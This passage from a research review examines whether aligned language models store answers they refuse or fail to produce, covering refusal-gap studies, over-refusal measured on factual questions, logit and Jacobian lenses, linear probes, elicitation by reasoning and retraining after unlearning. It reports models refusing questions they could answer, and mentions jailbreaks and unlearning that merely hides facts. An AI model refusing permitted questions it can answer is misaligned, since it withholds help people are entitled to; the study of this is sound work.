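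Mislabelled refusals do not explain the gap. Human reviewers found that 27.2% of a sample of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. When the researchers used an automatic screen to exclude these, the gap rose from 0.025 to 0.030 and its p-value fell to 0.003. If mislabelled refusals had produced the gap, excluding them should have shrunk it, so this result is the researchers' best reply to the doubt about statistical significance.

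The choice of questions matters more. The lead author initially selected the 29 questions, and the definition of the top group refers to topics that models frequently refuse. In a broader test, three language models rated the sensitivity of all 864 questions without seeing how often models refused them. This produced a set of 222 questions, including the original 29. The average gap on this set was zero, so the 193 added questions averaged slightly below zero.

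The researchers conclude that the effect is specific to the topics that safety training targets most directly. However, they still find a difference on the broader set when they compare the full distributions of model and human answers instead of the averages. They measure this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the 29 questions, the divergence was 0.259 for refused cases and 0.320 for answered cases. On the 222 questions, it was 0.318 and 0.346. Both differences were statistically significant.

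This second measure could favour refusals for a reason unrelated to knowledge. People disagree in surveys, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will be far from the human distribution even if it picks the most popular answer. If refusing spreads the remaining probability more evenly over the options, the distribution may move closer to the human one.

Relabelling the options also changes the scores. In one version of Tulu 3, reversing the labels changed the score of a sensitive question by 0.147 on average, and replacing the numbers with letters changed it by 0.099. Zahraei and Asgari reply that the changes went in both directions, so they add noise rather than a consistent bias, and that the measure is meant only for averages over many questions. However, reversing the labels raised the average score by 0.070, almost three times the gap under study. This would not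 affect the gap if refused and answered cases shifted equally, but the relabelling test does not compare the two.

### What a flat distribution would score

A comparison with chance would help more than another significance test. In the Jordan example, a model that spread its probability evenly over the four options would have an expected answer of 2.5 and a score of 0.83, only slightly below the 0.87 of the distribution presented as informed. Across the 15 published examples, an even spread would score between 0.51 and 0.98, with an average of 0.79. A score of 0.718 is below that average, so it is clearly not impressive in itself, although the 15 examples are not a random sample.

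Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, show how much such a baseline can matter. They asked 43 models 25 questions from a United States census survey and found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers, with many models favouring whichever option was labelled "A". After they averaged over different orders, the models' answers were on average no closer to the census data than to a flat distribution. The groups that the models seemed to represent best were those whose own answers were most evenly spread.

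That finding may not fully apply to the refusal study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw signs that instruction tuning brought models with more than 70 billion parameters closer to the census data. The distributions in the refusal study were also usually far from flat. On sensitive persona questions, their average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.70 bits, about the same as an 81–19 split between two options. However, the large majority of the questions in that average were answered rather than refused.

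In the expanded study, Zahraei and Asgari also tested more directly whether the withheld distributions contain knowledge about a country. If a model has formed an answer for Jordan, its distribution should favour the most common Jordanian answer over the most common answers elsewhere. They found only a weak preference of this kind, with most models scoring at or slightly above zero. The withheld distributions may therefore reflect a general sense of how people answer such questions, with the country's name adding little.

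### Refusals on factual questions

Agreement with a survey differs from knowledge of a fact. The average opinion in Jordan is a fact, but a question that asks a model to imagine being Jordanian has no single correct answer. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the population chose 1 and half chose 4, a model that divided its probability evenly between 2 and 3 would get a perfect score, even though nobody chose either answer. Researchers can check whether a withheld answer is right when the question is factual, such as what the capital of Washington is.

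Pan, Xu and colleagues studied refusals on factual questions in 16 models in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025). They let each model answer or refuse, then repeated the refused questions with instructions that required an answer. If the second answer was correct, the model had refused a question it could get right, which they call over-refusal. A correct second answer is stronger evidence of a withheld answer than first-token scores are, because the model has to produce the answer in full.

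They summarise the results in a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model becomes more likely to refuse exactly as questions become harder for it, and 0 if refusals have no relation to difficulty. A single reply does not reveal either probability, so the researchers estimate the index from four counts: refused or answered questions, each divided into those the model gets right and wrong. They assume that two correlated, normally distributed variables lie behind the counts, find the correlation $\rho$ that fits best, and convert it to a rank correlation:

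$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models had an average index of 0.48, ranging from 0.36 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 72B. A hypothetical model with that average index might refuse half of all questions and, if made to answer every question, get half wrong. Under the same statistical assumptions, it would answer about a third of the refused questions correctly. That share would be half if the model refused at random and zero if it refused only questions it would get wrong.

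Telling models to be more cautious made them refuse more questions, but they did not get much better at choosing which ones to refuse. In five models tested with four instructions, refusal rates varied widely while the index usually stayed about the same. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models.

These results make it likely that some factual refusals hide correct answers, although a few of the second answers will be lucky guesses. The results do not show that fine-tuning suppressed those answers, because Pan and colleagues did not test the same models before alignment. Pan and colleagues also explicitly allowed the models to refuse in the first round, which alone may have caused some of the refusals.

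## Reading the answer from hidden states

Making a model answer a question it has refused tests only what the model can produce. Its hidden states may contain information about the correct answer that never reaches the output. Researchers look for this information mainly with linear probes and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the hidden states of a middle layer. Probes have detected signs of correct answers that models did not produce in 1,000 attempts, although part of that result may reflect what the probe learned rather than knowledge stored in the model.

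### The logit lens

The output layer normally reads only the last layer's hidden state. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to an earlier layer as if that layer were the last:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, "norm" is the normalisation step before the output layer, and $W_U$ is the matrix of all the tokens' unembedding vectors. The formula gives every token a probability, so researchers can find the correct answer's rank at each layer. In an invented example, "Olympia" ranks 5,000th at layer 10, first at layer 24 and second after the last layer, behind "Seattle". This would suggest that the network retrieves the capital and that its final layers then rank the larger city above it. If the base model showed no late reversal, fine-tuning would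 be the likely cause.

The lens involves no training, so it cannot learn the answers from examples. But it assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last layer does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a "Jacobian lens":

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right) \qquad\qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

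The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how, on average over 1,000 prompts, a small change in the hidden state at position $t$ affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones. The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In Anthropic's Claude models, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens finds meaningful words at earlier layers where the logit lens does not.

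A lens can reveal steps in a calculation that the model never writes. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the Jacobian lens, 21 (4 + 17) reaches rank 1 first, then 42 (21 * 2), and finally 49.

Failing to find an answer with a lens is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Even the Jacobian lens gives mostly meaningless words in roughly the first third of the network, and its basic version covers only concepts expressed as single tokens. A related method, the tuned lens, uses a separate map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps and show the upcoming output instead. It is therefore a doubtful tool for finding a suppressed answer, because the model's output in these cases is wrong.

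### Linear probes

A linear probe takes in the hidden state from one layer and one token position, and gives out a prediction. If the question is whether a proposed answer is correct, the prediction is a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples, then test the probe on held-out examples. If the probe beats a suitable baseline, a simple rule can recover the label from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information.

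What a probe shows about a model's knowledge also depends on what the probe predicts. A probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly may only be detecting which questions are easy. A probe that marks "Seattle" as wrong may be detecting the model's uncertainty, which can be present even if its hidden states don't encode Olympia as the capital.

Early studies of latent knowledge mostly tested whether hidden states separate truth from falsehood. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used a method that needs no labels to find directions in hidden states that do this. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues probed hidden states at the answer tokens and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. They also used a probe to choose the best of 30 generated answers.

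Later work tried to separate the knowledge in a model's hidden states from the answers it outputs. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the correct option was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the probe for the model's choice was often over 90% accurate. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) similarly reports that whether a mathematics problem is solvable and whether the model will call it solvable can both be read from hidden states, but along different directions.

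A probe that is more accurate than a model's chosen answers is fairly weak evidence of hidden knowledge. A model that encodes the correct option but tends to choose "A" could still give the correct option a higher score than that option usually gets, and researchers could detect that from the output probabilities without a probe. To show that knowledge is hidden, they must compare the probe with the most accurate answers they can derive from those probabilities.

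### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make this comparison by defining knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Take a question $q$ with a set of correct answers $A$, which may include several wordings, and a set of plausible incorrect answers $B$. If $S(q,a)$ is the score that some method gives to answer $a$, the model's knowledge according to that method is

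$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

The measure is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the study used only one phrasing per question.

The table gives an invented example with four candidates for the capital of Washington.

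| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | No | 50% | 0.30 |
| Olympia | Yes | 20% | 0.60 |
| Tacoma | No | 5% | 0.10 |
| Spokane | No | 1% | 0.05 |

Each of the three pairs contains "Olympia" and a wrong answer. The output probabilities rank two pairs correctly, so $K$ is 2/3. The probe ranks all three correctly, so $K$ is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge.

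A model has hidden knowledge, under their definition, if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance. An external score may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use hidden states. Since nobody can test every possible external score, the study tested three:

- the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens
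- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- "P(True)", the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked to judge it.

### Testing for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked whom a person married, which company made a product, which record label represented a musician or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four types because each question has only one answer, and it is hard to guess.

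For every question, the researchers collected a greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. They added the true answer for the 64% of questions whose samples did not include it. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, then labeled each candidate as correct or incorrect. The researchers checked the labels by hand and found that, for every type of question, over 90% of the answers labeled correct were in fact correct.

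A linear probe computed the internal score from the model's hidden state for a question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because both answers belonged to the same question, the probe could not succeed just by recognising easy questions.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than all three external scores for every model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms (as 0.70 is to 0.50) than that of the best external score, which was always P(True). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) did especially well for Llama, so much of what Llama failed to generate still showed up in its output probabilities when it judged proposed answers.

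For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer in cases that made up 9% of all questions. The figure fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. Random scoring would seldom rank the true answer first. On the marriage questions, for example, the models generated an average of roughly 200 or more different answers per question.

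### How useful the hidden knowledge was

A probe that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones should be useful for selecting among a model's samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each selection method.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
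| Sampled answer the probe scores highest | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Same, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by only one to about three percentage points. Adding the true answer had a much larger effect, which supports the claim that some answers were recognisable but almost impossible to generate. Nobody could use that method in practice, because it requires knowing the true answer.

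Gemma gained the least from the probe, even though it had the largest gap in $K$. At least one sampled answer was correct for half of its questions, but the probe chose a correct answer for fewer than a quarter of all questions. The two measures differ because $K$ counts every correctly ordered pair, whereas choosing an answer requires the correct one to rank first. A large gap in $K$ therefore does not mean that many correct answers can be recovered from the model. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples the probe missed were guesses.

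One example of hidden knowledge is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The correct answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Each of two correct candidate answers was paired with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, compared with five for P(True), three for the whole-answer probability and two for the length-adjusted version.

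This example is less convincing than it looks because the question contains "Volvo", and a rule that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. The probe also gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8.0%, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 6.5%. It put the answers in the right order, but at the usual threshold of 50% it would have labelled all of them incorrect.

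### What this means for ranks

A high rank for the correct answer can indicate that the model knows it, but these results are further evidence that the model may know the answer even when its rank is low.

*Inside-Out* measured the probabilities of whole answers rather than the ranks of tokens, though, and an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples can still rank highly. The 20th-ranked opening word that Kim and No examined would be absent from 1,000 samples about 99% of the time. "Volvo Buses" ranked last among the six candidates as a whole answer, but its first word must have had a probability of at least 1.2%, because the model assigned that probability to "Volvo" alone. Some of the 9% might therefore count as hits in a study that checked the top 20 tokens.

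The study also gives no evidence that alignment fine-tuning caused the gap. Gekhman and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so the gap may already have existed in the base models. To find out, researchers could measure both kinds of $K$ before and after fine-tuning. If only the external $K$ fell, that would indicate suppression.

*LUMOS* (2026) raises the related objection that studies of model knowledge in general rarely check what the model saw in training. Without that check, a probe might be succeeding on a fact that never appeared in the training data, using clues in the question and answer.

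### What the probe may have learned

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the probe's training set to stop it from learning the answers from its training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody was the subject of a training question and the answer to a test question, or the reverse. A linear probe also has little capacity to store facts about particular people or products.

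The probe could still have learned a general preference for clean, standard names. Its correct training examples were greedy answers that exactly matched an entry in the question database, while its incorrect ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce stranger text. The true answers that the researchers added came from the same database, so the probe could rank them highly even if the model had no knowledge of them. A classifier given only the text of the questions and answers would show how much of the result this preference explains.

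Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show why such a control matters. They asked models to write conclusions from logical premises, then trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were easy to spot from the text alone.

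In a more controlled test, the researchers gave models a proposed conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. The researchers scored other ways of reading the model's answer by the chance that a valid conclusion would rank above an invalid one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A linear probe scored 0.964, and the difference between the model's own logits for "YES" and "NO" scored 0.887 without any training. Nearly all of the evidence was therefore present in the output logits, but a strong bias toward "YES" kept it from changing the answer. Correcting that bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

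In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The base version of the smallest model had the bias too, so in that model at least, the bias did not come from alignment.

Their explanation does not directly apply to *Inside-Out*. A constant bias toward one verdict shifts every candidate's score together, so it cannot change the order of the candidates or the value of $K$. P(True) ranks answers by the difference between two logits, as Villuri and colleagues did, and the probe still beat it. The results may disagree because checking a logical conclusion differs from recalling who published a record, or because of clues in the answer text.

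Villuri and colleagues also tested how much a probe can learn from such clues. When they removed the premises, which are needed to tell whether a conclusion follows, the probe's score fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. On wrong conclusions that used exactly the same words as the correct ones but in a different role, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The model was doing some real checking, but the overall score overstated how much.

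The wording of a question can be just as misleading. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on the hidden state just before the reply to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Kazei compared the probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On Kazei's own set of 784 questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, which was within the variation between test runs. On two other datasets, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points, and most of this advantage remained when Kazei applied a probe trained on one dataset to another.

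Probes can therefore find real information about a model's knowledge, but the amount varies greatly between models. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have made this information easier to read. But these probes predict whether an answer will be right, without identifying the right answer.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

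The probe in *Inside-Out* is given the proposed answer, whereas a model answering a question must come up with it. Reading "Volvo Buses" may activate links that the question alone does not. The hidden states for the question might therefore contain no trace of the answer, even though the model recognises the answer when it reads it. Luo and colleagues found a similar difference between reading a deleted grammar rule and using it.

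Recognition probably explains part of the gap between the probe and the whole-answer probability. It cannot explain the gap between the probe and P(True), because P(True) is also computed with the answer in the prompt. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) depended on a single prompt, so that comparison is uneven too. A fairer test would train a second classifier on all three external scores.

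Gurnee and colleagues provide causal evidence that a model can lose much of its ability to produce answers while still recognizing them. They found the ten words most strongly present in the Jacobian lens and removed the corresponding directions from the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Even the heaviest removal hardly affected the model's score on MMLU, where it chooses among given options. On TriviaQA, where it has to supply the answer itself, its score fell well below that of a smaller Claude model. The two tests contain different questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

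Recognition still helps distinguish forgetting from suppression, because a model that reliably picks out a hard-to-guess answer must have some information about it. But that information may be only a loose association, too weak to produce the answer without help. The model may never have been able to produce the answer, in which case fine-tuning did not suppress it.

### Information the model does not use

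A probe can find information that has little or no effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting the model's representation of a concept into two parts. The first part was a combination of up to 16 directions from the Jacobian lens, each linked to a word the model could say. It accounted for 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, and the second part was the rest of the representation.

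They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it replied, they swapped one of two parts of the representation of its choice for the matching part of another item's representation. Swapping the first part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the second part, adjusted to the same strength, did so in only 5%.

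A probe trained on labels can draw on either part, so its success might come mostly from information that the model cannot easily put into words. This could help explain why a probe sometimes recognises an answer that the model never generates, although Gurnee and colleagues did not apply their method to the questions in *Inside-Out*. It also means that a small intervention may not make the model generate the answer, even when a probe succeeds.

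A model may not use a word for its current task even when that word appears in the lens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or continue the text. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It evidently used other information to choose which language to write in.

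Reading an answer from a model's hidden states does not show whether that information affects the output. Evidence that the model has suppressed the answer is therefore stronger if researchers can make the answer appear by changing those states.

### Probes during refusal

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), a model was instructed to withhold an answer and never gave it. A linear probe still recovered the answer every time from the hidden state at the position where the model was about to refuse. The probe did equally well on ordinary tasks without refusals, so its result alone could not show whether the model would answer. Because the prompt caused the refusal, the test does not show what safety training does to an answer.

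Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that aligned models tend to refuse by themselves. They asked three models for numerical estimates of sensitive attributes of countries, occupations, politicians and invented names. They obtained answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Separately, they gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name, and trained a probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the resulting hidden state. Because the answers were numbers, they used a form of linear regression:

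$$\hat w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y$$

Each row of $A$ is the hidden state for one name, $y$ contains the model's answers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. For occupations, the predictions for Gemma 2 9B mostly correlated with the jailbroken answers at around 0.7. The two smaller models gave noticeably weaker results.

Unlike *Inside-Out*, this study also compares the fine-tuned models with their base models. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on base models, which answered the questions without a jailbreak, and applied them unchanged to the aligned versions. On many attributes, these probes predicted the aligned model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the aligned model itself, though they often did worse for politicians and invented names. When the transfer worked, alignment fine-tuning had made the model refuse but left the relevant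 representations largely in place. In the other cases, fine-tuning may have removed the information or only changed how the model represents it.

The study does not show that the models encoded correct answers that they did not generate. Many of the attributes have no reliable true value, so the probes learned to predict whatever number the model gave. The probes could also have relied on related information. For example, a hidden state that encodes how well an occupation pays could help predict many other attributes of that occupation, even if the model stored no separate values for them.

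To see whether the models used this information elsewhere, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare pairs of names. The resulting rankings correlated with the probe's predictions, which suggests that the same information affects more than one kind of answer. But the models usually refused these comparisons too, so the researchers again needed jailbreaks. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the information influences ordinary replies.

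Some refusals do not suppress a correct answer. Kazei found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B that controls whether a reply begins as a refusal. Pushing the hidden state away from refusal mostly produced confident wrong answers, while answers that were already correct stayed correct. All 147 of the model's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, so it had probably never learned the answers.

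## Drawing the answer out by reasoning, prompting and retraining

Elicitation is the most direct test of suppression, because the model has to produce the answer itself. If a model reliably gives the correct answer after a small intervention that carries no information about it, the information was already in the model. Suppose a fine-tuned model names Seattle as the capital of Washington, but switches to "Olympia" when its prompt includes a few correctly answered chemistry questions. Those questions contain nothing about Washington's capital, so the answer must have come from the model.

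### Teaching, hinting and guessing

In practice, it is hard to be sure that an intervention carries no information. There are three ways an intervention can produce a correct answer that the model did not know.

| Problem | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention teaches the answer | Retraining text states that Olympia is the capital | Test only facts that the retraining text neither states nor implies |
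| It hints at the answer | The prompt mentions that the capital is not the largest city | Use prompts or examples about unrelated subjects |
| It lets the model guess | The model has to name a city, and researchers count any correct attempt | Count wrong answers too, and require the model to be right most of the time |

Repeated attempts make guessing a serious problem. A model that picks at random among four cities has a 90% chance of naming the right one at least once in eight attempts, but less than a 3% chance of naming it in more than half of them. Requiring a majority of correct answers therefore rules out most random guessing, but not a lucky guess that the model repeats every time.

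Trying the same intervention on a never-trained reference model helps with all three problems, because its correct answers cannot come from stored knowledge.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall. They call a stored fact "encoded". Their test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

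One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the researchers show the model the Wikipedia text up to where Paterson's name appears. The model either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. To test knowledge, they remove the text and ask four questions. Two are differently worded direct questions whose answer is Paterson, and two are reverse questions whose answer is the band.

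The researchers collect eight responses to each question and calculate $g(q)$, the share of gradable responses that are correct. If $E_f$ is the set of two encoding tasks for fact $f$ and $Q_f$ is the set of four knowledge questions, then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } \exists\, q \in E_f:\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad f \text{ is known if } \forall\, q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model therefore encodes a fact if it passes either encoding task, but knows the fact only if it passes all four questions. The researchers test knowledge with and without thinking, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. They test encoding only without thinking, so that the model has less chance to work out a fact it has not stored.

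They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts, and with thinking 11% to 12%. (The paper's introduction puts the first range at 25% to 33%.)

Larger models stored more facts but did not necessarily recall them better. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it had encoded but could not recall without thinking rose to as much as 40%.

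### Rare facts and reverse questions

Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Earlier studies usually took such errors as a sign that models lack the capacity to store rare facts.

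Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

When the questions included multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were no longer harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers conclude that models store the link in both directions but cannot always use it to produce an answer. That conclusion is doubtful because the options turn one reverse question into several direct ones. A model choosing among four bands can check who played bass in each, which requires only the link from band to bassist.

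### How well the test establishes encoding

A model might infer the answer from the Wikipedia text without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model failed to encode 85% of the facts, so a small model can rarely infer the answer from the text alone. A larger model may infer more from the same text. A stricter control would use facts from articles about events after the model's training data ended.

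Two other checks support the test. Fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, so the encoding tasks seldom miss a fact that the model can recall. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required share of correct responses rose from 50% to 99%.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently and with or without the Wikipedia text, it would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. These figures resemble the published ones, even though every question in this example is equally easy. The same arithmetic widens the gap in recall between rare and popular facts. Results for the same fact are not independent in practice, so chance does not explain the whole gap. A fairer comparison would use the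 same direct question with and without the text.

The encoding tasks also test only one direction. They show that a model can produce Paterson's name when given the band's name, but not that it can do the reverse. For 40% to 50% of the facts that counted as not known, the larger models failed only on the reverse questions, and they may never have learned the link those questions require.

A recall failure need not come from fine-tuning. The researchers attribute these failures to questions that differ from the contexts in which the fact appeared during pretraining, and a base model could fail in the same way. The 13 models also do not include a base model paired with its fine-tuned version. The study therefore provides good evidence that models store facts they don't give, but little evidence of how often fine-tuning suppressed those facts.

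The researchers also suggest that the right context might bring out some of the hidden knowledge that probes detect, which includes answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

### What thinking adds

Thinking supplies no outside information, so it is a relatively clean way to elicit what a model already knows. In models trained to reason before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

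Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might make responses more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

More varied responses would increase the number of questions a model answers correctly at least once, but not the number it answers correctly nearly every time. Both numbers rose in the models trained to reason, so luck is not the main explanation. Most of the Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, answered more questions correctly at least once when thinking, but fewer nearly every time. If any correct attempt had counted as recall, thinking would have appeared to improve recall in these models.

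Inference is harder to rule out. The researchers point out that the facts require only one step and that thinking recovered at most 20% of facts that were not encoded. But the strongest models had failed to encode only about 40 to 110 facts each, and these were probably harder to infer as well as to recall. A model might not recall the capital of Washington but still work it out by remembering where the state legislature meets. In that case, thinking shows that the model has enough information to reach the answer, not that it stored the answer itself.

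### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Brief retraining can recover answers that no prompt draws out, but it can also teach the model those answers. If researchers retrain a model on "The capital of Washington is Olympia" and it then answers "Olympia", it may have learned the answer from the retraining.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the lost facts and testing it on the others. They study unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model. Retraining on some of the facts may bring back the others if unlearning only taught the model to hide them. It cannot bring them back if unlearning removed them, because the retraining text doesn't contain them.

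They also define removal exactly. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the original model and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the procedure has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, if a model has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the organisation had been founded in 1949, apart from random variation in training.

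Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so the researchers estimate it from behaviour. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and applied three unlearning methods. One penalised the facts, another disrupted the hidden states they produced, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others, with a recovery rate defined as

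$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Most of the knowledge that seemed lost was therefore still in the model.

The test requires independent facts. Retraining a model on "Salem" as the capital of Oregon does not teach it the capital of Washington, but several such examples could teach it that the largest city is often the wrong answer. To measure how much retraining helps a model that doesn't know the answers, the researchers made up people and their birth years, then retrained a model that had never seen them on some of these people. Its best accuracy on the remaining people was 31.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing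 among four options.

The recovery rate does not subtract this floor. For example, if the original model scored 60% and the unlearned model 54%, the recovery rate would be 90%. Subtracting a floor of 31% from both scores would lower it to 79%. The researchers could measure a floor only for the invented birth years, because they had no version of Llama pretrained without the historical events. Some of those events may be easier to guess than the birth years.

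When the researchers taught a model the invented birth years and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model without the facts would have about the same recovery rate if the original model's accuracy was above 90%. These two methods may have removed the facts, or hidden them in a way that the retraining did not undo.

To measure how well the test finds hidden facts, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain them. They taught it the birth years using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the rest to stop giving some of the answers. Accuracy on the hidden facts fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can evidently find facts suppressed person by person, but the researchers acknowledge that it might miss facts hidden in separate parts of the network, so failing to recover a fact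 does not prove that it was removed.

Zheng and colleagues used the same design in their biography experiment. Its results are easier to interpret because a model without the facts should score close to zero on open questions that require an exact answer.

### Recovery without the lost facts

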